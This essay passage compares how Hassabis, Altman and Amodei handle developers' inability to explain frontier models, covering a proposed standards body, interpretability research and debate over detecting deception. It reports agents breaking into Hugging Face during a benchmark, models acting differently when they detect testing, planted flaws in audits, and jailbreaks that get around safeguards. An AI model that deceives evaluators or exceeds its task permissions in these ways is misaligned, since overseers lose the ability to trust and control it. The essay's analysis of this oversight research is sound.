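In his July essay, which the institute republished under the same notice, Hassabis proposes that in the meantime the United States set up a standards body for the most capable models. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Industry would provide most of the money. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he wanted the body at work before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

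A model would count as frontier-class if it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, regardless of where it was made or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, models could be required to pass them before entering the American market. The tests would cover dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and check for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

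This would put a step of study between building a model and releasing it, and the argument for building first depends on study at that point. The reviewers would study almost entirely behaviour, though Hassabis also wants the tests to ensure that models produce human-readable text from which people can follow their reasoning. The plan doesn't require developers to explain a model's internal computation, unsurprisingly, since no frontier model would pass such a requirement given the state of the research. But behaviour is weakest as evidence when testing for deception, because a model may detect that it is being tested. It is also hard to see how the body would prove that a deception test is robust, because it would mostly have to check the test against deception that researchers had planted.

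A review before release also comes too late for anything a model does during training or inside the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while they were supposed to be working on a benchmark. The plan would catch such behaviour only if it appeared again under review, or if the slowdown power also covered development.

### Whether to regulate what nobody understands

In October 2026 Hassabis seemed to take a different position. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". 程 (2026) gives a longer version in Chinese in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, where Hassabis says it is quite wrong to regulate something we do not yet fully understand, because the rules will almost certainly be wrong. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026)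 gives the same account and presents the remark as a warning against rushing to legislate.

Taken literally, this would rule out his own proposal. In his July essay he wrote that understanding was falling behind, yet he also proposed tests that could become compulsory. The two positions are easier to reconcile if in October he was objecting to detailed legislation, which writes today's guesses about the technology into law and is slow to change. The standards body he proposed would start with voluntary tests, revise them often and make them binding only after they had been shown to work. It would also produce some of the understanding that he thinks good rules require. His later conduct supports this reading. On 1 December he publicly backed a statement on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called regulation and governance very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险*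 (2026).

Even so, he applies the principle only to rules, not to AI systems. If ignorance is a reason to hold back rules, which a legislature can repeal, it is at least as good a reason to hold back systems whose effects may be permanent. Hassabis accepts something like this when he allows for a coordinated slowdown, but he does not say how much ignorance should trigger one. He had also forecast that AI would match the full range of human cognitive abilities in three to five years, and in the October interview he shortened that to two to three years. This leaves less time to show that the tests work before anyone makes them compulsory.

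## How Anthropic describes the same gap

Altman and Hassabis admitted that they could not explain their models when interviewers asked. Dario Amodei, who worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic and becoming its chief executive, raised the subject himself in a long essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He also gave Anthropic a date for closing much of the gap.

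### Amodei's argument

People outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own systems work. Amodei thinks they are right to be alarmed, because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A video game character speaks a line because a programmer programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose those words or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

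He took his explanation from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The common short form, "grown, not built", is a little stronger. A developer sets the conditions of training but doesn't design the mechanisms that emerge, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. The comparison fits training better than it fits the finished model, because developers have the model's complete weights and gardeners have nothing like that for a plant.

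Amodei argues that many of the dangers of AI follow from this opacity. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people, and a developer that cannot look inside the model has to search for that tendency by interacting with it. He compared this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which can teach you something but is unreliable. The comparison is also a good reply to Altman's remark in Geneva that we can ask people to explain their thinking. Misuse raises a similar problem. A developer can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts. If it could see what knowledge the model contains, it might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also prevents models from being used for some work, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation.

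Amodei added that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking such thoughts. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 weakened that claim, because investigators found deliberate wrongdoing in the agents' written reasoning without using interpretability in Amodei's sense. He can still reply that this source of evidence is shrinking as models write down less of their reasoning.

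Amodei's urgency came from two forecasts. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. On those figures, interpretability would reach that point three to nine years after such systems arrived. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

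He proposed closing that gap by speeding up interpretability research and gaining more time for it. He said that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, aiming for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into their own efforts, and warned them that Anthropic would try to turn explanations into a commercial advantage if they did not. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, but thought it too early to mandate "brain scans" of models, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability. Even two full years would be shorter than his lowest estimate of the gap, so the plan also needs faster research.

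### The research behind his confidence

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, to find out whether a method that had worked on a one-layer network would work on a real product. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. Many of the features were abstract. Some responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, and others responded to deception or to security flaws in code.

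The researchers called a feature dead if it stayed inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the features were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. That leaves roughly 2.7 million working features in the middle autoencoder and 12 million in the largest, so an autoencoder eight times as big had only about four times as many. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in this model, he was evidently counting the dead ones, though some of those may represent things too rare to appear in the sample. He also thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so on either count most of them had not yet been found.

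One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They did this without retraining the model or telling it to play a part. Anthropic let the public try a version for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

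A feature for errors in computer code gave a more useful result. It was active on bugs in three programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English. Turning the feature up made the model invent an error message for correct code, and turning it far down made the model carry on as if a real bug were not there.

These experiments are good evidence that features help cause behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model normally uses them, since ten times a feature's usual maximum is far outside ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues also warned against reading much into a feature for deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a model needs some representation of lying to summarise a spy novel.

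In 2025 Anthropic moved from studying single features to studying the steps between them. *Circuit Tracing* describes a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace the multi-layer perceptrons so that researchers can work with features they can interpret instead of neurons they cannot. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has weight 0.5, it adds 1.5 to "Texas". The researchers then draw all the large contributions as a map of the route from the prompt to the answer.

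Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards the answer.

Anthropic's researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they had found only a small part of the mechanism, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. The method also takes as given which parts of the text the model's attention steps draw on, without explaining why. A quarter is impressive for a first attempt, but the researchers chose the prompts themselves and the prompts were short, while an agent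 may process many thousands of words in an afternoon.

### How the three companies differ

None of the three leaders claims to be able to explain how a frontier model computes its answers, and all three companies employ people to work on the problem. Hassabis contrasts AI with botany and Amodei compares it to growing a plant, but both mean that training produces things nobody designed.

| | Altman (OpenAI) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Amodei (Anthropic) |
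|---|---|---|---|
| What he admits | OpenAI has not solved interpretability | Analysis techniques are not sophisticated enough | Developers do not understand how their own creations work |
| Comparison | A human brain, whose owner we trust without explaining its neurons | Neuroscience, which studies a brain by recording and experiment | A plant that someone grows, and an MRI scan to examine it |
| What stands in for inner understanding | Known behaviour and, later, written reasoning | Experiments after building, and outside tests | Tests, partial interpretability and outside evaluators |
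| What follows for releases | In 2024, no reason to wait; in 2026, safety may set the pace | Review before release, at first voluntary | Slower progress in capabilities, but no wait for a full explanation |
| Deadline for understanding | None | None; he wanted a standards body at work by the end of 2026 | 2027, for detecting most problems |

Altman and Amodei's main factual disagreement is about model behaviour. Altman said in 2024 that the behaviour of OpenAI's models was extremely well characterized. Amodei wrote a year later that, without understanding the mechanisms, developers cannot meaningfully predict whether a model will take harmful actions nobody intended. The two claims are compatible if Altman meant everyday behaviour and Amodei meant rare or hidden behaviour.

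They also differ over what interpretability can achieve. Amodei felt in 2025 that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", while Google DeepMind's interpretability team was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. Otherwise, they differ mostly in emphasis. Altman treats the gap as something a developer can work around, Hassabis treats it as a stage in the science, and Amodei treats it as a danger in itself.

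### Whether looking inside would reveal deception

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, answered Amodei within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post written in a personal capacity. He accepted that a deceptive model could fool tests of its behaviour, but argued that interpretability would not be a reliable method either. Its tools leave errors and unexplained remainders, so a search that finds no deception cannot show that there is none. For example, the reconstructions produced by the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, which could leave up to 35 per cent unexplained.

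Nanda still wants the research to continue, as one of several imperfect defences. Amodei could accept much of this. He wrote that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that every advance helps to diagnose problems, and he imagined developers using scans together with other methods, as a doctor does. But Anthropic's 2027 goal includes the word "reliably", and they disagree about that. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Nanda's team was turning to a pragmatic approach, which fits his more modest view.

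Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's history of the field, describes a similar mood by 2024 and 2025. Features that had seemed precise proved vague on closer inspection, and one that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. Amodei was therefore unusually hopeful for the time, though he had newer evidence, from the tracing work, than most of those who were disappointed.

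### Whether the admission exaggerates

Some critics think "we do not understand them" makes an ordinary situation sound sinister. Henry, for example, accepts that no one fully understands these models but regards that as normal in a young field. Amodei partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the things people understand in principle but not in detail.

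None of those is a product, so they do not refute his claim about the history of technology. Medicine comes closer to refuting it, because doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works. They relied on its observed effects, much as Altman would have us rely on a model's behaviour. "Unprecedented" is therefore too strong for the ignorance alone. But unlike aspirin, a model may be able to recognise when it is being tested and act differently.

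Others suspect that Anthropic's admission is marketing. Quartz wrote that Amodei's long essay of January 2026 on the dangers of AI "also reads as a positioning statement". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for restraint. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, and Amodei said openly that he hoped to sell explanations. But researchers at rival companies say much the same, so the admission does not depend on his word. If anything, self-interest gives more reason to doubt the hopeful half of his argument, where he writes of a breakthrough within reach and of 30 million features.

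### Releasing models that nobody can explain

Anthropic also sells models it says it does not understand, so it differs from OpenAI much less in practice than in language. Selling them does not contradict Amodei's 2025 essay. He found it unacceptable for humanity to be "totally" ignorant of very powerful systems, and Anthropic is not totally ignorant, since it can trace a quarter of some short prompts.

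Amodei gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argues that if careful developers stayed out, others would build the same systems with less care. A successful company that publishes its safety methods can also push its competitors to adopt them, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The defence gives Anthropic a reason to take part, but it would apply equally well whether the company understood a tenth of its model or nine tenths, so it doesn't establish how much understanding is enough for a release.

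### The 2027 target in late 2026

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that understanding would not catch up unless capabilities slowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time for dangerous behaviour was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought there were now models worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Hassabis's argument for building first, except that Amodei thinks the time for study has come.

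*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei named interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from the extra time, and compared it to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei's reason, quoted by Ball, is that Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit" in its own reports. Evaluators can check what the company does and knows, but they cannot explain what the company itself cannot.

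The November essay says that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. But none of the five principles it proposes for legislation would require developers to explain a model. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research to make later ones more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The wait does not apply to releases, and two weeks is very little time to study how a model works, because that research can take hours for one short prompt.

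Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, has been blunter than his chief executive. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. On 1 September 2026 he wrote, in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Alignment auditors search a model for hidden goals or bad tendencies, and he said they would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. A week later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

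Anthropic has made some progress towards its target. In an exercise that Amodei described in 2025, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools. By January 2026, he wrote, the company was using such tools to audit new models before release. But the person responsible for stress-testing is asking for new interpretability-based techniques, which strongly suggests that the existing ones do not yet detect most problems reliably. Anthropic had not met the target by early December 2026. "By 2027" could be read loosely to mean the end of that year, but nothing the company's leaders said in the autumn suggests that they expect to meet it.

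It may also be hard to tell if they do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. To show that it has met its 2027 goal of having a tool that detects most of a model's problems, for example, Anthropic would need to know roughly how many there are, and so far it can know that only for the problems its own researchers have planted.
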